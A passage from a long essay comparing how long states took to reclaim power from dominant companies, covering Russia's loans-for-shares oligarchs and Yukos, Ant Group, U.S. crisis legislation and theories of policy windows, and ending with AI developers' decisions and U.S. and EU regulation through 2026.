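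Critics say that the scheme gave away the best of Russian industry, but Treisman disagrees. The shares were worth at most a tenth of the Russian stock market. By his estimate, Khodorkovsky, Potanin and Boris Berezovsky got a combined discount of $185 million on their three main stakes, while the Soviet-era managers of two other oil companies got $542 million. State share sales in other countries typically had discounts of about a third. But his own account weakens this defence, because more than once a disqualified bidder tore open his envelope to show an offer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars above the winning one. Some of those bidders may not have had the cash, but if even one did, the state lost far more on that sale than the gap between the price and the market value.

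The timing also had a political purpose. Lenders could not auction the shares until after the presidential election of June 1996, which the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, was widely expected to win. He would probably have cancelled the deals, so the lenders had a strong reason to keep Boris Yeltsin in office. Vladimir Gusinsky used his television network, NTV, to support Yeltsin's campaign. Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister, thought Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without the scheme. Treisman is less sure, because the businessmen already had good reason to fear a return to communism, and Gusinsky had won nothing in the auctions.

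Yeltsin won, and Potanin and Berezovsky both took government posts for a while. Berezovsky told the *Financial Times* that he and six other bankers controlled half the economy. Treisman calls the claim "demonstrable nonsense" and puts the bankers' main industrial companies at about 6 per cent of national output, or perhaps 15 per cent on generous assumptions. He also finds that the bankers lost almost all their main fights with the government in the next few years. On that evidence they had less quasi-sovereign power than Morgan in 1907. The best evidence that they had such power is their control of national television in a close election, but they used it to help a president stay in power rather than to replace him.

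### Putin and Yukos

Vladimir Putin became acting president on the last day of 1999 and won the election in March 2000. As in 1901, a change of president led the state to act. In June the police arrested Gusinsky, whose network had criticised Putin and the war in Chechnya. He was free within days. In July he agreed to sell his media group to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the state had used his detention as a bargaining tool.

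On 28 July 2000 Putin met about twenty leading businessmen at the Kremlin. Most accounts describe an informal deal under which he would not reopen the privatisations of the 1990s if they stayed out of politics. Nobody published the terms, and participants have disagreed about what Putin promised. An unwritten deal suited Putin better than a law would have, because he could decide later who had broken it.

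Khodorkovsky financed opposition parties, complained to Putin in person about official corruption and discussed selling a large share of Yukos to an American oil company. On 25 October 2003 armed officers arrested him on his plane in Siberia. The tax authorities then sent Yukos bills that grew to more than $20 billion. On 19 December 2004 the state auctioned the company's main production unit, Yuganskneftegaz, for about $9.4 billion. An unknown company that had existed for about two weeks won the auction, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that company within days. Rosneft's chairman was Igor Sechin, one of Putin's closest aides.

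The total lag was about nine years from the first auction, but only fourteen months passed between Khodorkovsky's arrest and the sale.

Yukos had avoided a great deal of tax through companies registered in low-tax regions, so the case against it had some basis. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that most of the tax claims were lawful. It also found that the company had only four days to study at least 43,000 pages of evidence before its first trial, and that the state had collected the debts too quickly and harshly. The court did not find proof of a political motive, but in 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague decided that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. The tribunal ordered Russia to pay the former majority owners about $50 billion.

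### Jack Ma's speech and the Ant flotation

Ant Group, the financial company that Jack Ma built out of the online retailer Alibaba, ran one of China's two dominant mobile payment systems. It also arranged loans to hundreds of millions of people, mostly with money from banks, which bore nearly all the risk. Ant became important to the whole financial system around 2013, when it began offering payment customers a savings fund that soon rivalled large banks' deposits in size.

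On 24 October 2020 Ma told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent only against collateral, and he mocked international banking rules as an old people's club. Senior officials were in the audience. Regulators summoned him on 2 November and published draft rules that would have made lenders like Ant put up much more of their own money. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's flotation, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant had planned to raise about $34 billion, which would have been a world record. Dalrymple's essay, reprinted by DT Next, puts the flotation at over $310 billion, which was roughly the value of the whole company.

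In December the competition regulator opened an investigation into Alibaba for making merchants sell only on its site, and on 10 April 2021 it fined the company $2.75 billion. The state had taken ten days to halt the flotation and less than six months to impose the fine. Alibaba accepted the fine without appealing. Ma largely disappeared from public view until February 2025, when he shook hands with President Xi Jinping at a televised meeting of entrepreneurs.

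Ma's speech was the trigger, but regulators had been working on tighter rules for financial conglomerates before he gave it, just as Congress had been working on railroad bills before the Wabash ruling. They had good reason to worry, since a firm that earns fees on loans and leaves the losses to banks has an incentive to lend too much. Oddly, though, they approved the flotation and then stopped it days after a rude speech. When officials enforce a rule only after a company's founder has insulted them, other companies learn more about the risk of insulting officials than about safe lending.

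### Hearings or arrests

| Country | Financiers gain the power | Trigger | First state response | State in control | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1895 | Panic of October 1907 | Aldrich-Vreeland Act, 7 months later | 1935 | 40 years |
| Russia | 1995 | New president, start of 2000 | Arrest of Gusinsky, under 6 months later | 2004 | 9 years |
| China | About 2013 | Ma's speech, October 2020 | Flotation halted, 10 days later | 2021 | About 8 years |

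The start dates for Russia and China are the weakest, since the financiers there gained power gradually and may never have had as much as Morgan. In both countries, most of the lag passed before the state tried to act, and once Putin and Xi wanted to, no opponent could delay them for long.

Russia and China did not need new laws to act against their oligarchs. Russia used its tax code and China a competition law in force since 2008, much as Theodore Roosevelt had used the Sherman Act against Northern Securities. But Roosevelt could easily have lost that case, while Yukos's lawyers had no realistic chance of winning a case in Moscow that the Kremlin wanted them to lose. A government that can lose in court has to collect evidence and choose its cases carefully, which slows it down but also protects people who have merely annoyed those in power.

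States with strong legal systems could sometimes act quickly too. In March 1933 the American government closed every bank in the country and had a statute to justify it within five days of Roosevelt's taking office, while Congress and the courts kept working. But it acted only after thousands of banks had failed. The government moved quickly when almost everybody, including the bankers, wanted it to step in, but slowly when it had to settle who should control the banks for good.

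In the United States the power went to a board. In 1913 Congress gave its members long, overlapping terms so that no president could appoint all of them in two terms in office. Bankers kept some influence through the regional Reserve Banks, and critics have long argued that it was too much. In Russia the state formally regained its oil fields, but an aide to the president chaired the company that held them. Treisman writes that the oligarchs' firms were attractive targets for "the new security service businessmen of President Putin's entourage". Other businessmen kept their fortunes as long as they were loyal, so control passed from one small group to another. China falls between the two. Borrowers and merchants probably gained from the new rules, and no known associate of Xi took over Ant, but the public had no part in the decision and could not reverse it.

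The effect on investment is harder to measure. Between 1999 and 2003 the oil output of the companies that oligarchs had bought through loans for shares rose by 62 per cent, compared with 15 per cent at three state-owned companies, including Rosneft. The Kremlin therefore moved Yukos's best fields from a fast-growing company to a slow-growing one. Growth in Russia's oil output fell from about 9 per cent in 2004 to about 2 per cent in 2005, although some of the easy gains from reviving old Soviet wells had probably run out by then. Investors did not flee, and by Treisman's calculation $150 million invested in a basket of Russian shares in late 1995 would have been worth $5.2 billion by May 2008, more than three years after the seizure. High oil prices caused much of that gain and could have hidden a lot of damage.

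Alibaba's shares lost about three-quarters of their value in the two years after Ma's speech, partly because of China's Covid lockdowns, a property slump and rising interest rates abroad. Dalrymple cites the crackdown, along with Washington's recent orders against an AI developer, as evidence that states can still control their companies. He is right, but he says much less about how founders and investors respond. If one man can change the rules at will, they have good reason to keep their companies small, stay quiet or move their money abroad, and the investments they decide against do not appear in any statistics.

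America's slowness was also expensive. Congress had the Pujo committee's draft bills in 1913, and millions of people lost their savings when banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Some of those failures had causes that no 1913 bill addressed, such as the collapse of farm prices. But if the Federal Reserve had been under one clear authority in 1932, it might have kept buying bonds when the regional Reserve Banks stopped.

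## How long each case took, and which crises led to action

In the seven cases so far, the state took about eight to fifty years to gain control of the company. The table uses the preferred dates from the earlier sections and counts lawsuits, arrests, statutes and orders as responses. Lags are in years, and the last column gives the shortest and longest lags a historian could defend using other dates.

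| Case | Gains power | First statute | State in control | Trigger | Response time | Total lag | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson's Bay Company | 1821 | 1868 | 1870 | None | None | 49 | 3–200 |
| East India Company | 1765 | 1773 | 1784–88 | Credit crisis, June 1772 | About a year | 19–23 | 19–101 |
| American railroads | About 1870 | 1887 | 1906–11 | Wabash ruling, October 1886 | 102 days | 36–41 | 36–49 |
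| Standard Oil | About 1880 | 1890 | 1911 | President McKinley's death, September 1901 | 5 months | 31 | 21–42 |
| American bankers | 1895 | 1908 | 1935 | Panic of October 1907 | 7 months | 40 | 6–40 |
| Russian oligarchs | 1995 | No new one | 2004 | New president, start of 2000 | Under 6 months | 9 | 4–9 |
| Ant Group and Alibaba | About 2013 | No new one | 2021 | Jack Ma's speech, October 2020 | 10 days | About 8 | 7–8 |

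### How far the dates move the answer

The two chartered companies have the widest ranges, because both gained their powers in stages and lost them in stages.

The bankers' lag falls from forty years to six if the count starts in 1907 and ends with the Federal Reserve Act. The later start assumes that Morgan was merely a contractor in 1895. Many histories end with the Act, though the events of 1932 make that date hard to defend. Standard Oil's lag is 21 years if its power dates from 1890, when, by one estimate, its market share peaked, and 42 if counted from its Cleveland purchases in 1872 to the antitrust laws of 1914. Starting with the Pacific Railway Act of 1862 adds eight years to the railroads' lag. The range is narrow for Russia and China because those cases were short.

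Using the preferred dates, the median lag across the seven cases is 31 years, which is the figure for Standard Oil. The median falls to seven years if we use the shortest defensible lag for every case, and rises to 42 if we use the longest. Whether states "usually" need about thirty years therefore depends mostly on which dates we use.

The date of the first statute also depends on which law is counted. Illinois had a railroad commission in 1871, sixteen years before Congress created one, so a historian of state government would say that lawmakers responded to the railroads almost at once. The bankers' first statute dates from 1908 if Congress's stopgap response to the panic of 1907 counts, and from 1913 if the count starts with the Federal Reserve Act.

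In all four cases where a British or American legislature passed a law to control a company that resisted, the state took longer to make the law work than it had taken to get it passed, whichever of these dates is used for the bankers. The East India Company governed Bengal for eight years before the Regulating Act, and for another 11 to 15 before it had to obey. For the railroads, 17 years passed before the federal law and another 19 to 24 before the law worked. For Standard Oil, the two periods were 10 and 21 years. For the bankers, they were 13 and 27 years, or 18 and 22 if the law of 1913 is counted as the first.

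### Long waits and quick responses

The seven cases suggest a pattern in which a company holds its power for years while politicians complain and bills fail. Then a crisis occurs, and the government acts within a year. After that, the company, the courts or a weak regulator prevents the action from having much effect for another decade or two.

Few of the triggers were crises in the ordinary sense. Two were financial crashes, in 1772 and 1907. The others were a court ruling, two changes of president and a rude speech. McKinley's murder shocked the country but had nothing to do with the oil industry. The Bengal famine and the railroad strike of 1877 killed far more people than any event in the table, but led to no law that reclaimed power.

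Historians choose the trigger in hindsight and naturally pick an event shortly before the state acted, which makes the quick responses less impressive. Counting the 1877 strike as the trigger for action on the railroads would make the response time almost ten years instead of 102 days. It is better to start from an event whose importance nobody disputes and measure how long the state then took to act.

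### Four emergencies outside the cases

In each of these emergencies, Congress passed a law within a year. Only some of the emergencies involved a power that private companies held, so they are better evidence of how quickly Congress responds than of how long it takes to reclaim power.

| Emergency | Law | Days | Had anyone drafted a bill beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* sinks, 15 April 1912 | Radio Act, 13 August 1912 | 120 | Yes, several were before Congress |
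| First reports of elixir deaths, 11 October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 25 June 1938 | 257 | Yes, but without its most important clause |
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, 1 August 1946 | 360 | Yes, but Congress replaced it |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Aviation and Transportation Security Act, 19 November 2001 | 69 | No, the Senate bill came ten days later |

The US government was already close to regulating radio when the *Titanic* sank, although the disaster usually gets the credit for the Radio Act of 1912, including in *August 1912*, a page from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a federal laboratory. The Act made broadcasters get a licence and required trained operators to listen for distress calls from passenger ships. The government had signed an international radio agreement in Berlin in 1906, and according to United States Early Radio History,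 the Senate ratified it on 3 April 1912, twelve days before the sinking. Several bills to carry it out were pending.

Opposition caused the earlier delay. After the Senate's failure to ratify the agreement in 1908, government departments led by the Navy pressed harder for a law because of that failure, while commercial companies and amateurs fought any rule that would affect them (Howeth 1963, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*). Congress had also acted more slowly after the liner *Republic* sank in January 1909. A radio call saved 1,200 people, and Congress took about seventeen months to require radios on large passenger ships. It seems to have felt less urgency after that rescue than after some 1,500 people died on the *Titanic*.

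The elixir case is the best documented. In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee firm, the S.E. Massengill Company, sold a useful drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The firm had checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for safety. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article in the magazine of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. Selling an untested drug was legal, and the firm would have broken no law if it had called the medicine a "solution". The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label was false, since the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the mixture contained none.

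A bill to replace the old drug law had been before Congress since 12 June 1933. Cavers, who helped draft the bill, writes about it in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Senator Royal Copeland later admitted that he had introduced it without reading all of it. Patent medicine makers wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a suspect product in many places at once, and apple growers wanted judges to second-guess its limits on pesticide residues. In 1936 the House voted the bill down by 190 to 70 because it preferred to leave drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which had lobbied hard to keep the job. Newspapers that relied partly on drug advertising barely mentioned any of this.

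After the deaths, Copeland added a measure that was not in the 1933 bill. It barred companies from selling a new drug until the government had found it not unsafe. The Senate passed the measure in May 1938 without debate, and a fuller version went into the main bill. The tragedy produced the clause people now remember the law for, but it only hastened the rest of the law. Cavers thought there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass.

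Lobbying continued after the children's deaths. In March 1938, five months after the first reports of the deaths, Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission. In June the House passed the main bill with a clause that would have let any one of more than eighty district courts block a regulation nationwide. The agriculture secretary had said it would be better to keep the old law than to accept such a clause. House and Senate negotiators softened the clause a few days later.

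The Atomic Energy Act took the longest of the four. War Department lawyers had drafted a bill before the bombing of Hiroshima, and its supporters introduced it in October 1945, expecting it to pass quickly. Scientists who had worked on the bomb objected to the bill's secrecy rules and to the influence it would give the armed forces. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that December, and the law President Truman signed the next summer put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy. No private company held this power, and the dispute was over which part of the state should have it.

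Airport screening is closer to a case of reclamation. Airlines had been responsible for checking passengers since 1973, and they hired contractors, who often paid badly and could not keep staff. On 11 October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, the Senate voted 100 to 0 to make the screeners federal employees. The House preferred contractors under federal supervision, which delayed the law by about a month. Congress gave the government one year to put its own staff in the airports, and the government met the deadline.

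Having a bill ready did not make Congress faster in these four cases, since the quickest law had no prior bill and the slowest had a complete one. A better predictor of speed is whether anyone with influence disagreed about who should have the power. When the Senate debated airport screening, hardly anyone defended the existing contractors, while the atomic scientists organised against the War Department's bill within weeks. A draft still helps, because it contains work that nobody can do well in two months. The drug law, for example, followed five years of committee hearings.

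The delay between passing a law and taking control also varied. It was long for the Radio Act of 1912. In 1923 a court held that the government could not refuse a licence to a qualified applicant, and in 1926 another held that it could not make a station keep to its assigned wavelength. Stations then largely chose their own wavelengths until Congress passed a new law in February 1927, fifteen years after the *Titanic* sank. By contrast, federal screeners took over airport screening within a year of the law that created them, and the Atomic Energy Commission took charge of the bomb programme five months after the Atomic Energy Act.

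The drug law's new clause also worked from the day Roosevelt signed it, because a company had to apply and wait before selling a new drug, and the FDA did not need to win a lawsuit first. The railroads began to obey the Interstate Commerce Commission only after the Hepburn Act put them in a similar position, where they had to obey an order or go to court themselves. States seem to gain control quickly when they do the job with their own staff or when a company needs permission before it acts. The twenty-year delays came where a regulator had to take a company to court after it had acted.

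### A seizure that failed

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a steel strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the nation's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running them as agents of the government. On 2 June, 55 days later, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had no power to order the seizure.

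Truman had no statute to rely on, so he claimed that his constitutional powers as president and commander-in-chief let him seize the mills. But in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. Instead, it let them seek a court order postponing a strike for eighty days. Truman didn't use this option because he thought it unfair to a union that had already postponed its strike for longer. He also asked Congress to legislate, and it did nothing. After the ruling he returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

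A statute authorized Woodrow Wilson to take over the railroads in 1917, and Congress approved Franklin Roosevelt's closing of the banks within days. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, he had neither a statute nor the approval of Congress. The emergency made the seizure possible but could not make up for the lack of either.

### Why one event leads to a law and another does not

Most explanations start with the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes how concern about problems, work on solutions, and changes in elections and public mood develop separately. Congress acts when the three come together, in what Kingdon called a policy window. The window closes quickly, so much depends on whether someone has a proposal ready.

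Kingdon's scheme helps explain the long waits. The Pujo committee had draft banking laws in 1913, but the politics did not favour most of them until 1933. The trusts faced a statute, an angry public and several thousand pages of complaints, but they were safe until the presidency changed hands. The scheme also helps explain triggers such as the Wabash ruling, which hurt nobody in particular but removed the excuse that the states were dealing with the problem. Its weakness is that it can fit nearly any case, because after a law passes it is always possible to say that a window was open.

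Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) offers a narrower theory that is easier to test. It defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, harms a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and to officials at about the same time. The elixir deaths fit every part of this definition. In 1937 the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out that dinitrophenol, another recklessly sold drug, had been killing and blinding people for years, and that cinchophen, which doctors gave for rheumatism, had destroyed patients' livers. Those deaths came one at a time in different towns, and Congress did nothing. Birkland also found that events matter most where organised experts can use them. Earthquakes led to more sustained activity in Congress than hurricanes did because scientists and engineers had formed a lobby around earthquakes, and no comparable group existed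 for hurricanes.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones attribute the delays to limited attention. Politicians can't follow everything, so they watch a few indicators and ignore the rest. Errors accumulate until they make a large, sudden correction. Parliament is a fair example, since it looked seriously at India only about once every twenty years, though a fixed schedule prompted those reviews.

The elixir deaths seem to have influenced mostly people who already knew about the bill that became the 1938 drug law, including Copeland, the FDA's officials and the women's organisations that supported it. Cavers's evidence suggests that pressure from the wider public was weak. Newspapers and radio stations warned the whole country about the elixir but hardly reported the bill, and five months after it became law, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it.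 This is closer to Birkland's idea than to the simplest account, in which a tragedy angers the public and the public forces politicians to regulate. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin call that account, an alternative to the theory that industries get the rules they want, a commonplace among scholars of regulation in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), which examines the 1938 law.

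In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that governments expand in a crisis and then shrink, but not to their earlier size, because officials and beneficiaries defend the new powers and people get used to them. The railroads went back to their owners in 1920 with a much stronger regulator over them. Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 using a statute left over from the First World War. Federal employees still do most of the screening at American airports, 25 years after the September 11 attacks.

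Crises do not always enlarge the government permanently. The emergency currency of 1908 expired in 1915, a year later than Congress had first planned, and Truman had to return the steel mills he had seized. Higgs found that the depression of the 1890s, during which the Treasury hired Morgan, enlarged the government very little, because President Cleveland and his allies did not believe that it should grow. Higgs saw lasting growth as a loss of liberty, but it also leaves the state with standing powers that can help it respond faster. The case of 1933 suggests that the same statute can reduce liberty and provide those powers.

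### Whether laws made in a crisis are bad laws

The law professor Roberta Romano thinks the middle of an emergency is the worst time to legislate. In an earlier essay, *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she argued that major American financial laws are "invariably crisis driven". In her account, Congress acts when it knows least about what went wrong, so it turns to existing proposals whether or not they suit the problem. The flaws then stay because opponents can block a repeal at so many points in American government.

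Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, argues that the mistakes last because groups form around a new law and defend it, and the largest firms may come to like it. She quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then running Goldman Sachs, saying that burdensome regulation acts as "a bit of a moat around our business". If she is right, a law passed after a crisis to curb an industry's power can end up protecting its largest firms.

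Her test covers 25 banking laws, passed between 1927 and 2010, that a federal agency had listed as the most important. She counted a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during one of three banking crises or within two years of the end of one. Ten laws qualified. In one statistical test, she found that the crisis-driven laws bunch together in time more than chance would allow. That is nearly true by definition, since she had labelled the laws by when they passed.

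Her other test is better because it pools all 25 laws to estimate whether Congress was more likely to pass one in a crisis year. The odds were nearly four times as high. Congress passed 40 per cent of the laws during the crisis periods, which cover 21 of the 84 years, so it passed them at about twice the yearly rate of quiet times.

*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) rejects most of this. It follows seven laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the pandemic relief act of 2020, and finds that close elections and a giant bank merger could set off major legislation, just as a crash could. It also finds that people who promote a proposal rarely get it through without substantial changes. This matches what happened to Aldrich's plan for a bankers' central bank, which Carter Glass and then Woodrow Wilson rewrote. *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge,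 2022) ranks laws by how often later texts cite them, and finds that the crisis theory fits securities laws well but banking laws much less well. Romano thinks this list is unsuitable for her question.

Romano and her critics are partly addressing different questions. In her 2024 paper, Romano claims that Congress never leaves a financial crisis unanswered, and all three crises she examines did lead to laws. Her critics ask whether a law needs a crisis, and her own figures show that most of the laws passed without one, which is a retreat from "invariably". The second question matters more to a government that wants to act before a disaster, and the answer is fairly encouraging.

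It is harder to say whether the crisis laws were worse. Romano shows that they contain more regulation, are more complicated and lead to more rules afterwards, although this effect was considerably weaker for one of the three crises. She notes that more regulation need not be bad policy, and she does not measure whether the laws worked.

The cases here give her some support. The Regulating Act of 1773 was a condition of a bailout, and Parliament failed to specify whether the governor's council or the court had the final word in Bengal. The Radio Act of 1912 required officials to issue licences but gave them hardly any power to refuse. In both cases, somebody with more time might have noticed the gap.

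The Interstate Commerce Act doesn't fit her argument well, however. Congress spent nearly twenty years on it, and it was still too vague to survive the Supreme Court. The trouble was disagreement about what the law was for, which another year of hearings would not have settled. The 1938 drug law doesn't fit well either, because its most hurried part turned out to be its best. Ballentine credits that part with keeping thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of birth defects in Europe, from doing the same damage in the United States. She was writing for the FDA, which has an interest in saying so, but the agency did keep the drug off the American market in the early 1960s. Congress tightened the rules in 1962 by passing another bill that was already pending when the disaster happened.

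Romano proposes giving crisis laws an expiry date and a compulsory review, so that legislators return to them when they know more (The Regulatory Review, *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation*, 2013). The East India Company's charters worked roughly this way, with a perfunctory review in 1793 and a serious one in 1813. But an expiry date also gives the industry a fixed date around which to lobby for the law to lapse. The Aldrich-Vreeland Act of 1908 instead provided a temporary fix for the currency and set up a commission to study a permanent one. The resulting law was better informed, but the country went five more years without a central bank.

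### What so few cases can't show

The four emergencies are famous because Congress responded to them. A proper test of whether crises lead to action would also include the disasters that led to none, and nobody has a full list of those. Examples include the drugs that Campbell complained about, the Bengal famine, the strike of 1877 and presumably hundreds of shipwrecks. Even if only one disaster in fifty led to a law, a history of the laws would still show a disaster before each one. The cases therefore show how fast governments moved when they did act, but not how likely a government is to act after a crisis.

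The cases are also not independent of one another. Five of the seven involve Britain, its former colonies or both, and the three American ones overlap in time and share presidents, judges and campaigners. Congress wrote the Hepburn Act differently because of the Commission's defeats over railroad rates, and the reformers who attacked the trusts went on to attack the bankers. Counting the American cases as three separate confirmations of a pattern exaggerates the evidence. In the two fast cases outside that group, the governments did not have to worry much about losing in court, so it is impossible to tell from this sample whether speed came from the type of government, the period or the companies' youth.

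We also cannot know what would have happened without the trigger. The elixir case is the easiest to guess, because the bill was already far advanced. Congress would probably have passed a drug law in 1938 or 1939 anyway, though probably without the clause on new drugs. The Sherman Act cases are much harder to guess. McKinley might have changed his mind about the trusts in his second term, or the next president might have sued them in 1905.

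Romano's method partly solves this problem. She took her crises from economists and her laws from a government list, so she did not build either list by looking for matches in the other. Doing the same for reclamation would require a list of every company that ever held quasi-sovereign power, including those that kept it, and a separate list of shocks. Even good lists may not allow prediction if *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* is right that it is nearly impossible to know beforehand which events will move Congress. For example, by April 1912 the Navy had been asking for a radio law for four years, but it could not have foreseen that the Titanic would sink.

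## AI developers and governments, 2022 to December 2026

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 to make what became the Claude models. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. These companies have begun to make a few decisions that most people would expect officials to make, though none of them collects taxes or commands soldiers. In June 2026 the American government overruled one of those decisions in a single afternoon. Congress has still not passed a law defining when the government may do so.

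### What the companies decide

In 2026, Anthropic decided who could use a model that is good at breaking into computers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners, for defending computer systems. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards that refuse many requests about hacking. A bank that wanted Mythos 5 and didn't get it could ask Anthropic again but had no official to appeal to, much as the Knickerbocker had nobody to turn to after Morgan refused to help it in 1907.

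Developers also set terms for military use of their models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

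The companies also choose how fast to build stronger models. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, left that choice to them, saying, "If they want to slow it down, they should," according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. No law required the pause or governed when training could resume.

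Some of these decisions fit the definition of quasi-sovereign power better than others. Access to Mythos 5 fits best, because an administration official said in June that no other model reached its level. Terms for military use fit less well, since the Pentagon also has contracts of up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google and xAI. No single company controls the pace of development, because a company that slows down alone mostly gives its rivals time to catch up.

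### The comparison with the East India Company

Dalrymple's essay on technology firms and the East India Company first appeared in *The New York Times* in August 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*. His best example is Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, which carried Ukraine's battlefield communications after Russian strikes destroyed ground systems in 2022. Musk declined to enable coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea that year, reportedly thwarting a Ukrainian drone attack. Dalrymple points out that the East India Company's directors at least had a charter and the Crown behind them when they made decisions about war.

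Starlink's power comes from satellites, however, and Dalrymple gives no equally strong example for AI models. He concedes that technology firms have neither standing armies nor conquered territory. The East India Company had about 200,000 troops by 1803. He also compares Nvidia, a chip maker that investors value at more than $5 trillion, with Germany, whose annual output is about the same. But Nvidia's valuation reflects decades of expected profits, while the German figure covers one year's output. Nvidia's yearly sales are less than a tenth of German output.

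Two other differences matter more for the delay. The company held a legal monopoly, so people in Britain could not trade with Bengal through a competitor and people in Bengal could not choose another tax collector, whereas a customer who dislikes Anthropic's terms can go to OpenAI or Google. The company's officials also worked five months' sail from London, while the American developers' offices, staff and much of their computing equipment are within reach of American courts and police.

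The comparison works better for money and influence. The largest technology firms spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, and Dalrymple counts roughly one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. He warns that once a company is big enough, its solvency becomes a public interest, as the East India Company's did in 1772. He is more optimistic about state control than his description of Hastings as an "oligarch" suggests. He writes that the American state "retains the whip hand", citing its treatment of Anthropic as evidence.

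### Statutes and orders, 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and share the results of their safety tests. No known model had needed that many at the time. Officials could learn about a dangerous model this way but could not stop its release. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

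The European Union began earlier, with the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act in April 2021. The proposal barely covered general-purpose models because few people outside the industry were using them. Negotiators added a chapter on them after ChatGPT came out. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and a year later developers of general-purpose models had to start documenting them. Those with the largest models also had to assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

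The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An EU law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for AI in high-risk uses to December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

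The Commission opened an investigation of Apple in March 2024 under a separate 2022 law on large digital platforms and fined the company thirteen months later. If it had opened a case against an AI developer on the first possible day and worked at the same speed, it would issue its first fine in September 2027.

American states acted before Congress, as they had with the railroads. California's legislature passed a bill in August 2024 that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed a milder law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, protect employees who report dangers, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or within one day if people are at immediate risk. The maximum penalty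 is $1 million per violation.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. WXXI News reported in October 2026, in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, that developers would have to register with the state from November and that the Act would take effect on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law in force since the start of 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, so it affects developers' customers more than developers.

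The federal government has tried to block state AI laws without setting its own rules to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state's statute. The courts could still limit the states because a model serves customers in all fifty at once. Roughly the same objection defeated Illinois's railroad law in the Wabash case of 1886.

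### The Pentagon's label

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public in February 2026. According to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera, the company rejected Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand to remove its two restrictions. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March, Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two separate statutes, which let the Pentagon bar Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. The government had never before publicly applied that label to an American company.

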